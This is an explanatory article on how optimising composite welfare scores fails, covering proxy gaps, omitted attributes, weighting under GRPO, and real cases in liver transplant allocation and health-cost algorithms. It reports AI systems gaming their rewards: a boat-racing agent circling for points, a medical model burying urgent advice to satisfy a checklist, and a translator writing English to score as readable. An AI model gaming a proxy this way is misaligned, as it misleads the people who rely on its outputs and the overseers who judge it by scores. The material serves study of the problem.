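# Optimising composite welfare objectives with learned policies: proxy exploitation and extreme outcomes

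## What a composite welfare objective is and how optimising it can fail

A composite welfare objective is a score that combines several measurements of how well people are doing into one number, which stands in for their overall welfare. A government might combine life expectancy, average income and an index of equality, while an online platform might combine clicks with survey answers about satisfaction. A committee that uses the score to choose between outcomes can reject a high-scoring outcome that looks odd, but training a computer program to maximise the score includes no such check. The program may then raise the score while people's welfare stays the same or falls. It may also do exactly what the formula rewards and reach an extreme that nobody had in mind when they wrote the formula.

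### Components, weights and policies

Write $W$ for intended welfare: whatever the designers, or the people affected, want to improve, whether or not anyone can measure it. Nobody can hand $W$ to a computer. Designers can hand over a list of components $m_1, \dots, m_K$, each of them a measured quantity, and weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, which fix how much one unit of each component counts. An aggregation rule turns these into a single score $S$. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum:

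$$S = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_K m_K$$

Each component of $S$, like $S$ as a whole, is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is harder to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true objective and its measured substitute the proxy gap. They attribute it to compression, because a single number has to represent many features at once and very different outcomes can get the same score. With two equally weighted components, an outcome rated 9 and 1 gets the same $S$ as one rated 5 and 5, even if $W$ differs greatly between them.

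A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. A learned policy is trained to maximise the expected value of $S$. Training uses the expected value because the same action can turn out well or badly by chance.

Economists usually attach weights to people. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, borrow a function from welfare economics that multiplies each person's utility under a policy by that person's weight, then averages over the population. Many objectives need two sets of weights, one to combine each person's health and income and another to combine the results across people. Weighting everyone equally is also a choice, and Rosenfeld and Xu point out that a program trained only to predict accurately already maximises a welfare function in which a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone and everyone has equal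 weight.

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a policy by trial and error. At each step the program observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the state changes. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, often with later rewards counting for less, and the policy's value is its average return over many runs. Training tries out actions, makes those that led to high returns more likely, and repeats this many times. Successive policies tend to score higher, though the last may not be the best possible. If the reward is $S$, training favours actions only for their effect on $S$.

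Proxy exploitation, which machine learning researchers call reward hacking, means raising the measured score in ways that do not raise $W$, or that lower it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made a version of this idea exact. Let $J_S(\pi)$ and $J_W(\pi)$ be the expected score and the expected intended welfare under policy $\pi$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

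$$J_S(\pi') > J_S(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_W(\pi') < J_W(\pi)$$

so that a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress and is a loss.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the reward never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

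The reversal returns if the robot can choose its actions with probabilities. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 but has a true value of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every probabilistic policy is available, a proxy and a true objective are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. They acknowledge that unhackability is a strict standard. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee, but even when such a pair of policies exists, training may never move from the better one to the worse one.

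### Three sources of failure

Suppose a city trains a policy to divide its annual health budget of 10 million. This can go wrong in three places.

The measures may miss part of $W$. The city scores each division of the budget by the number of clinic appointments and by patients' answers to a satisfaction survey. Home visits to housebound people add nothing to the first and very little to the second, so the policy moves their funding into short clinic slots. Both components rise and the housebound get sicker. (Under some conditions the loss from an omitted attribute has no limit at all.)

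The aggregation rule may favour an extreme even when every measure is perfect. Suppose the city has 10 million to spend and knows that each million buys 20 years of healthy life in the northern district and 19 in the southern one, however much it has already spent there. If the score is total years, spending everything in the north yields 200, an even split 195, and spending everything in the south 190. The maximum is a corner allocation, meaning one at the edge of what is possible. The south gets nothing because its clinics are 5 per cent less productive. Someone who cares only about total years should accept that result. If residents also want every district to have a working clinic, the formula is wrong, and more accurate data will not fix it. If each further million bought fewer years than the one before, the best allocation would usually fund both districts. Other rules, including the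 minimum, can also favour extremes.

Training on the composite score may produce a policy that does not reflect the priorities set by the weights. The city cares most about heart disease, so it puts a weight of 0.7 on preventing heart attacks and 0.3 on shortening waiting lists. Spending affects waiting lists within weeks but takes years to affect heart attacks, and the monthly count of heart attacks also varies by chance. Trial and error therefore provides a clear signal from waiting lists and almost none from heart attacks, so the learned policy mostly targets waiting lists. A mismatch in the scales of the two components can have the same effect.

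These failures need different repairs. Counting home visits would help the housebound but not the southern district, which needs a different formula. In the heart-disease case, the measures and the formula may both be sound. To check, the city could calculate the long-run score of a policy that spends more on heart care. If that score is higher than the trained policy's, the training is at fault.

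### Goodhart, Campbell and reward hacking

People worried about measures becoming targets long before there were learned policies. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England, including Charles Goodhart, found that the amount of money people held in the United Kingdom was steadily related to incomes and interest rates. If that relation held, the Bank could control money growth through interest rates instead of direct limits on bank lending, and it dropped those limits in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, the broad money supply, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than the relation predicted. Goodhart thought this was partly because the new policy had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. Similar relations broke down in other countries, and the breakdown was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen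 as its guide.

At a conference in Australia in 1975, Goodhart remarked half-jokingly that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The conference paper reappeared as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

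The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes the two discoveries as independent and puts Campbell's first; versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. The law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, some American police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes gave burglars lighter sentences for confessing to additional unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed. In another, contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test.

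In all these cases people adapt to exploit a weak spot in the measure, but a learned policy's search for a higher score can find one without human help. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) put reward hacking on the field's agenda as one of five practical research problems, with Goodhart's law as one of its sources. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose designer notices that successful cleaning goes along with bleach use, and so rewards bleach use. The robot then pours bleach down the drain to earn the reward.

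Within months, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real case, in which a program was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

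Researchers in both literatures proposed combining measures to reduce proxy exploitation. Campbell, like many others, assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, though he knew of a sceptic. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a combination of rewards, such as their average or minimum, might be harder to exploit than a single reward, but warned that some bad behaviour could still fool all of them. A composite objective is therefore partly a defence against proxy exploitation, but its weights and aggregation rule are two sources of error that a single measure does not have.

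### Current uses

Online platforms rank posts and products by scores that can combine several predicted user reactions. Health services can allocate care by scores that weigh expected benefit against urgency. Researchers train tax policies in simulated economies, using rewards that balance total income against equality.

Rosenfeld and Xu argue that learning in social settings always allocates something scarce, even where the designers see only a prediction problem. Their example is a school with money to help some of its students pass a graduation exam. The school trains a model on past participants and picks the students the aid seems most likely to help. This maximises the number of successes but doesn't account for who gets the help or how much passing matters to each student. Some selected students may decline, and others may learn to look like good candidates.

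The best-documented recent cases come from language models. Developers train some of them on several rewards at once, and others on a rubric, a checklist of criteria that a second model marks. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores, which is $S$ with checklist items as the components. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on checklists clearly beat training on plain ratings and improved agreement with human preferences.

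A year later, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reported how such training affected medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on a weighted sum of checklist items, and its checklist score on a medical benchmark rose from 26.6 to 32.1. They also scored the model on held-out criteria, which were not used in training. Physicians had written these to assess whether an answer gets the key decision right for the patient. That score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

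All three sources of failure appear to have contributed here. No item on the checklist penalised burying urgent advice. Because the item scores were summed, minor items made up for a missed critical one. A reminder to stay hydrated could score as much as a correct judgement of urgency and was far easier for the model to produce, so training was likely to reinforce it.

The researchers could partly separate these causes. When they kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, giving credit only if an answer met every item in a group, they recovered about a third of the loss. Cutting the length of the answers by 42 per cent recovered almost nothing. A language model scored both measures, so the figures cannot replace a clinician's judgement. Still, when two models from different families compared answers without seeing any checklist, they chose the untrained model's answer in about 66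 and 94 per cent of pairs. The same kind of training did raise the average score across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue from 39.2 to 45.6, so the method does not always fail.

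## Choosing what to measure, and what happens to what is left out

The medical checklist had no item for burying urgent advice, and the city's health score had no entry for home visits. Every list of components leaves something out. An omission does little harm if the omitted quantity stays roughly constant while the policy improves everything else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when the omitted quantity falls instead, and how far.

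### A model of omission

Their model describes the world by $L$ numbers, called attributes, each of them something people care about. True utility $U$, which represents intended welfare, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited. A function $R$ adds up what a state of the world uses, and only states with $R \le 0$ are possible. Raising any attribute raises $R$. Each attribute $k$ also has a minimum value $b_k$.

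The designer writes a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, where $J < L$. An optimiser then moves the world step by step through possible states until the proxy is as high as possible. The model includes no other assumptions about how the optimiser searches. The proxy measures its $J$ attributes without error, so every loss in the model comes from the attributes the designer left out.

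Theorem 1 covers the case where the world settles down. Take any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it mentions. If the state converges to some final state $s^*$, then every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor:

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned } k$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the world has settled while some attribute the proxy omits is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly frees some resource, which can be used to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, because lowering the omitted attribute doesn't affect the score. The optimiser can therefore still raise the score, which contradicts the assumption that the world had settled.

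An attribute left out of the objective has a weight of zero, so the optimiser will give up any amount of it for any gain in an attribute that is included. It would trade a thousand units of community well-being for a thousandth of a unit of advertising revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem unsurprising, and add that the final state need not be bad. How bad it is depends on what life is like when the omitted attributes are at their minimum.

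### A recommender with four attributes

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue ($A$), engagement quality ($B$), content diversity ($C$) and community well-being ($D$), and true utility is the sum $A + B + C + D$. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer settles for $A + B$ as the proxy.

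To put numbers on it, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with a simple chronological feed, which is good for diversity and well-being and bad for revenue. The optimiser might then pass through these states:

| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | Proxy $A+B$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
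| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout the table. True utility rises with it for the first half, peaks at 20, and then falls below its starting value. Someone who checked the system early would have had good reason to be pleased, because both measures were rising.

The turn occurs because resource use depends on the squares of the attributes, so each further unit of an attribute uses more resource than the last. At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough resource for about seven times as much revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one. At (7, 7, 1, 1) giving up a little diversity allows only a seventh as much revenue, but the optimiser still makes the exchange. Its last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and removes two units of diversity and well-being combined.

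Picking a different pair of attributes would not have helped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tested all six possible pairs as proxies, and optimising any of them eventually left true utility lower than at the start.

### When the loss has no limit

The damage in the table stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the damage can be arbitrarily large.

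One condition is that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The other condition is that some unmentioned attribute has a sufficiently low floor. Given compactness, by the theorem, there is a threshold for each combination of a level $u$, an incomplete proxy of the kind described and an unmentioned attribute. If the attribute's floor is below that threshold, final utility is guaranteed to be $u$ or less. Conversely, without compactness, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

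The same swap argument applies here. The set of possible states with utility at least $u$ is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor allows it, lowering the unmentioned attribute at that state and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one gives a possible state with a higher proxy score than any in the set. An optimiser that keeps moving towards the highest proxy score must therefore leave the set and reach a state with utility below $u$.

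Compactness can fail. Suppose two goods share a budget of 10 at constant prices, and people value each extra unit of either good equally, however much they already have. An optimiser that sees only one good can move from (5, 5) to (1000, −990), and utility is still 10. It has wrecked one good and produced exactly as much of the other. This stops being true once extra units become less valuable or more expensive to produce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture both effects in a ratio they call sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute:

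$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial R / \partial s_i}$$

Compactness follows if this ratio never rises as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks towards zero, provided that $U$ and $R$ are sums of separate terms for each attribute and the cost of an extra unit never drops to zero. The condition on the ratio is not unusual, because diminishing returns are a normal assumption about health, money and most other things a welfare score contains.

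The low floor is the more demanding requirement. In the recommender example, the loss is limited even if well-being can go negative, because the constraint squares well-being, so pushing it below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. Changing the constraint to $A^2 + D \le 100$, where $A$ is revenue and $D$ is well-being, removes this limit because each unit of well-being now uses one unit of resource. True utility is $A + D$, and the proxy is $A$ alone. The best possible state has a utility of about 100. If well-being has a floor of 0, the optimiser ends with revenue of 10 and utility of 10. If the floor is −300, revenue ends at 20 and utility at −280. If it is −9,900, revenue ends at 100 and utility at −9,800. The loss is finite for any given floor, but it can be made as large as you like by lowering the floor.

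The model's most questionable assumption is that the optimiser can always raise the proxy by sacrificing what it leaves out. This is plausible for home visits and clinic appointments, which compete for the same nurses. Other goods tend to increase together. A treatment that makes patients healthier usually makes them more satisfied too, so a policy that pursues either will deliver some of both. Besides knowing what the proxy omits, a designer has to know whether it draws on the same money, time or attention as the measured goods, and how bad things are when it runs out.

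### Cost in place of illness

Places on a care programme and donated livers are scarce in this way, and health systems have allocated both by score. The two scores discussed below are predictions that developers fitted to past records, without reinforcement learning, and health systems used them to rank patients. But giving a fixed number of places to the highest scorers maximises the total score of those chosen, and Theorem 1 doesn't depend on how that total is maximised.

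American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them additional help. One widely used program covered 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, slides on the research. The program was meant to find people who were going to get sick, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Cost is a natural stand-in for sickness, since sick people's care generally costs more.

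*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the program had given the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients have worse access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on White patients with the same needs. Because the score was based on bills, it did not count illness that went untreated.

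They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. If the number of places stayed the same, about 2.6 times as many Black patients would get one. The estimate does not come from observing a corrected score in use.

The software predicted costs accurately, and a better prediction would have reproduced the gap in spending more closely. The recommender's proxy contains some of what people want and leaves out the rest, whereas nobody wants high medical bills for their own sake. Cost was useful only because it tracked illness, and it did so less well for one group than for another.

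### Five years in place of a lifetime

Since 20 March 2018, a national algorithm has determined which adult on the United Kingdom's waiting list gets the first offer of most livers from brain-dead donors. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, expected it to gain more years of life from transplanted livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Each patient's Transplant Benefit Score is their predicted survival with the liver on offer minus their predicted survival without it. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the developers used registry data to fit one statistical model to survival on the waiting list and another to survival after a transplant. The developers then simulated the resulting allocation on patients whose data had not been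 used to fit the models.

The score counts survival only up to five years, because the developers lacked data for longer periods. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that younger patients are more likely than older ones to survive five years without a transplant, and about as likely to survive five years with one. With this cut-off, the difference between predicted survival with and without a transplant is therefore smaller for younger patients.

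Suppose a policy allocates livers by the years of life a transplant would add within the next five years, giving no weight to later years. A 30-year-old who would live 3 of those five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one scores 1.5. A 62-year-old who would live 1.5 without and 4.4 with one scores 2.9 and gets the liver, even though the younger patient might have gained 30 years over a whole lifetime and the older one 12.

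The cut-off also makes predicted survival after a transplant nearly the same for most groups of patients, at roughly 4.5 years, because about 85 per cent of recipients survive five years. The score subtracts predicted survival without a transplant from this figure, so it depends almost entirely on how soon someone would die without a new liver. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the earlier system already ranked patients by need, and accounting for survival after the transplant was supposed to be the reason for replacing it.

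In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had already objected that a five-year cap understates what younger patients gain. Attia, Webb and colleagues later measured this in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), using the ages and blood results of patients assessed in Edinburgh over two decades. Older patients whose disease was too mild to qualify for the UK waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. Patient charities cited this finding in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) when they asked for the algorithm to change.

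A different fault affected patients with liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) brought it to wide attention in *The Lancet*. According to Narayanan and colleagues, critics showed that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant means less predicted benefit from one, and in the scheme's first three years the score rarely directed a liver to a patient with cancer. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups from separate data, so nobody could spot the implausible prediction by reading the coefficients of either model.

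The transplant service's statisticians had already been working on the problem. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reported that cancer patients made up 21 per cent of the waiting list but received 12 per cent of the transplants. The statisticians found that one cause was a lack of data on later deaths. Most patients receive a transplant, die or leave the list within two years, so the registry holds very few deaths after that point, and the prediction of survival without a transplant was largely guesswork for the last three years of the five-year window. They replaced that part of the model with estimates based on published death rates.

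Fourteen versions of a score for allocating livers were compared in simulations with 559 donors. The version that produced the most patient-years, 4,131, put a cancer patient first in line for only 3 per cent of the livers, and was rejected for that reason. The recommended version produced 3,886 patient-years and put cancer patients first for 15 per cent. A policy trained to maximise patient-years would not have been rewarded for giving up those 245 patient-years to put more cancer patients first.

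The service updated the score on 4 October 2022, five months before the *Lancet* article appeared. The main published defence, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), came in July 2023 from clinicians in Leeds and London rather than from the service. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the defence is essentially that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the new score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) replied for the critics in the same issue, under the same title.

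The point about deaths matters because reducing deaths on the list was one of the scheme's two aims. Attia, Webb and colleagues accept that short-term deaths on the list fell after 2018 and that death rates evened out across age groups. The longer-term results are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, before the scheme 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The scheme also replaced regional offering with national offering, and the pandemic happened during this period, so neither the good years nor the bad ones can be attributed to the score alone.

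A formal review followed. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with a liver disease that typically appears in their twenties or thirties, the September 2025 draft recommended a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, and a way for patients to appeal. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) listed work on the effect of these recommendations as still under way. A month later, the service's medical director, Manas (2025), announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. Manas named two people to lead its implementation, including Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* critique.

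### Adding more measures

Measuring more attributes improves the outcome in the recommender example. True utility starts at 16 and falls to 10 when the proxy includes only revenue, or to 14.1 when it includes two attributes. With three of the four attributes, the proxy is still incomplete, but true utility rises to 17.3. With all four, it reaches 20.

That good result depends on the zero floor. Suppose instead that well-being can fall to −300, as in the earlier version, and that engagement quality and diversity are added, each using resources equal to its square, as revenue does. Utility ends at −280 if the proxy contains only revenue, and at about −265 if it also contains quality and diversity. The two extra measures recover less than 15 points of a loss of about 380, because the proxy still omits well-being, where nearly all the damage occurs. The number of measures in a score is a poor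 guide to its safety if the missing one has the lowest floor.

The liver score also shows how easily people can mistake adding an input for broadening the target. It uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, listed prominently in official descriptions of the scheme, to predict survival over five years. A twenty-ninth input would make that prediction a little more accurate, but survival beyond five years would still not count. The American cost score had the same weakness. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the choice of target often matters more for fairness than the list of inputs, although public discussion tends to concentrate on the inputs.

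Changing the target is harder, because what a score leaves out is usually hard to measure. The measures already in use tend to be ones that were already recorded, such as costs in billing records and five-year survival in the registry. A designer who adds another measure will probably choose the next easiest to collect, which may not be the one that matters most. The liver reviewers want quality of life in the score, but they and PSC Support agree that there are no validated tools for measuring it in this setting. A poor measure could distort the ranking in new ways, but leaving quality of life out gives it a weight of zero, which is almost certainly a worse estimate than a poor measure would give.

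The same reasoning applies to survival after year five. Any forecast of a patient's remaining lifetime would be rough, but most recipients are still alive at five years, so counting their later years as zero is wrong. Counting whole lifetimes, however, would move livers from older patients to younger ones, and might undo the evening-out of death rates across ages. Someone has to decide whether the scheme should save the most years or give each patient a similar chance of survival, because more data cannot settle that choice.

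Correcting an objective can also shift a loss from one group to another. When the transplant statisticians corrected the treatment of cancer, their recommended version gave 43 per cent of livers to people in their sixties, against 37 per cent in practice. The share going to adults under 40 fell from 16 to 14 per cent. Cancer patients are older on average, so treating them fairly slightly increased the existing disadvantage to younger patients. The statisticians noticed only because they had tabulated the ages of the simulated recipients, which the score did not reward.

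Measurement is still worthwhile, and improving a single measure can bring a large gain. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that replacing cost with illness would more than double the number of Black patients who get help. To make optimisation safer, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead propose keeping attributes outside the proxy unchanged or letting people revise the proxy as conditions change. Even with a complete list of attributes, the designer would still have to choose their weights, since the recommender reaches 20 only if its proxy weights all four attributes correctly.

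## Adding up different criteria: scale, weights and compensation

The effect of each weight in a composite score depends on the units of its component, so the weights alone don't show which component matters most. Suppose a health service scores plans by adding 0.7 points for each healthy year per patient and subtracting 0.3 for each day spent waiting. If plans typically differ by 0.1 healthy years and 20 days of waiting, those differences are worth 0.07 points and 6 points. Waiting time then decides almost every comparison, even though health has more than twice the weight. If the service measured waits in months and kept the weight of 0.3, a typical difference in waiting would be worth 0.2 points.

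A careful designer accounts for units when choosing weights. Each component's effect on training also depends on how much its score varies among the options being compared, because a component cannot affect the choice if every option scores the same on it.

### From spread to influence

Developers train many language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, perhaps eight. A scoring program rates every answer on $K$ components, $R_1, \dots, R_K$, with any written weights already multiplied in, and adds them into a total $R$. Training then subtracts the group's average total $\bar R$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how far the totals typically lie from their average:

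$$A = \frac{R - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

The result is the answer's advantage, $A$. Training makes an answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and pushes harder the further $A$ is from zero.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely each component tracks this signal. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of component $R_i$, and let $X_i$ be the sum of its covariances with the other components. In a very large group, the covariance of the component with the advantage is

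$$\text{Cov}(R_i, A) = \frac{\text{Cov}(R_i, R)}{\sigma} = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma}$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, because training has already divided by $\sigma$, so only $\sigma_i$ remains to divide by:

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma \, \sigma_i}$$

If the components are uncorrelated, $X_i$ is zero and the correlation is simply $\sigma_i / \sigma$.

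If a training signal is the sum of two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, its variance is 26 and its standard deviation is about 5.10. The first component's correlation with the signal is $1/5.10 \approx 0.20$, and the second's is $5/5.10 \approx 0.98$. Squaring these correlations gives the components' shares of the signal's variance, about 4 and 96 per cent.

A stated weight changes a component's influence on the composite only by scaling that component's spread. Suppose two uncorrelated components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, and the designer gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Their weighted standard deviations are 0.7 and 1.5, and their correlations with the composite are 0.42 and 0.91, so the component with the smaller weight still dominates. The first component would need five times the weight of the second to have equal influence.

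The division by $\sigma$ does not cause this. The variant Dr. GRPO omits it, and the correlations stay the same, because dividing a whole group's scores by one number does not change how its answers compare. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) replaces $\sigma$ with a divisor built from the correlations between components. On programming tasks, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 47.3 per cent under GRPO to 51.5 per cent. But this divisor also rescales every answer in a group by the same factor, so each component keeps the same share of the signal within the group.

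Whether a dominant component is a training fault depends on where its spread comes from. If the answers really do differ that much on it, then following it maximises the written sum, and the designer has chosen the wrong weights. If the spread is mostly noise, training can fail to maximise even the written sum. Ichihara and colleagues tested the noisy case with 50 options, each with a fixed hidden value. They set three rewards to that value plus noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward from the middle one. The same option was best on all three, but GRPO learned slowly or not at all on the two less noisy rewards. Noisy monthly counts of heart attacks would similarly obscure the effects of better care.

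### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues then trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using BLEURT to score accuracy and jReadability to score readability. The readability scores varied more. For Llama, their standard deviations were 0.16 to 0.23 across different kinds of test text, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 for the accuracy scores.

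When trained with GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English instead. Given a passage about technology and working from home, it returned a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

Their remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each component within the group before adding:

$$A^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i - \bar R_i}{\sigma_i}$$

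Every component now has the same spread. If they are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the signal, which is about 0.71 for two components. Changing a component's units has no effect, so days and months would give the same result. The scores for Llama on unseen texts were:

| Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% (by definition) |
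| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The last column comes from comparisons of the translations by GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model that was not used in training. The two scores add up to 1.32 for the base model, 1.35 for MO-GRPO and 1.50 for GRPO. GRPO therefore did best on the stated objective but produced the worst translator.

The readability formula was also at fault, because it gave high marks to text in the wrong language. A parallel experiment with translation into Chinese helps to separate the two problems. After GRPO training, 68.7 per cent of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7 per cent before training and 5.6 per cent under MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language. The share under GRPO fell to 1.2 per cent, and the judge preferred its translations to the base model's 71.5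 per cent of the time, up from 33.2 per cent. With the same penalty, MO-GRPO reached 74.0 per cent. Most of its advantage therefore disappeared once the obvious flaw in the measure was fixed, which suggests that equalising the spreads is most useful when designers don't know what flaws their measures have.

GRPO does not always do this kind of damage. With Sarashina, a Japanese model, it lowered accuracy from 0.66 to 0.62, but the judge still preferred the trained model to the base model 66 per cent of the time. With MO-GRPO, the judge preferred the trained model 76.8 per cent of the time.

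The same pattern has appeared in messenger RNA design. *ProMORNA* (2026) describes a model trained to design messenger RNA with a reward that combines five metrics. When the developers summed the metrics before standardising, predicted stability and translation efficiency dominated early training, and they improved while the other metrics deteriorated. Standardising each metric first, with some additional damping, made training stable.

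### The price of equal influence

Standardising divides scores by their spread, which is sometimes small because there is nothing to learn from the differences. Suppose eight answers are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 0.001 because the scoring program is slightly erratic. Standardising makes those random differences as large as real differences in readability. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a single total reward, the error in each update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. Standardising every component separately extends the problem to each of them.

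GRPO can magnify a minor reward component even when the components are not standardised separately. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), researchers trained language-model agents with a reward that included a bonus for prediction at each step. When all attempts in a group do equally well at the task, only the bonus varies. Its coefficient then cancels out, because it multiplies both the differences between attempts and the standard deviation that divides them. Training collapsed every time, even when the researchers changed the coefficient tenfold.

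Giving every reward the same spread can also erase priorities that the designer intended. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a problem when objectives differ in importance, as safety and style do, or when one measure is less reliable than another. The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) cover four attempts to standardise each reward separately, none of which beat the existing baseline. The diagnosis was that minor rewards had diluted the signal for correct answers. But one run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against the method itself.

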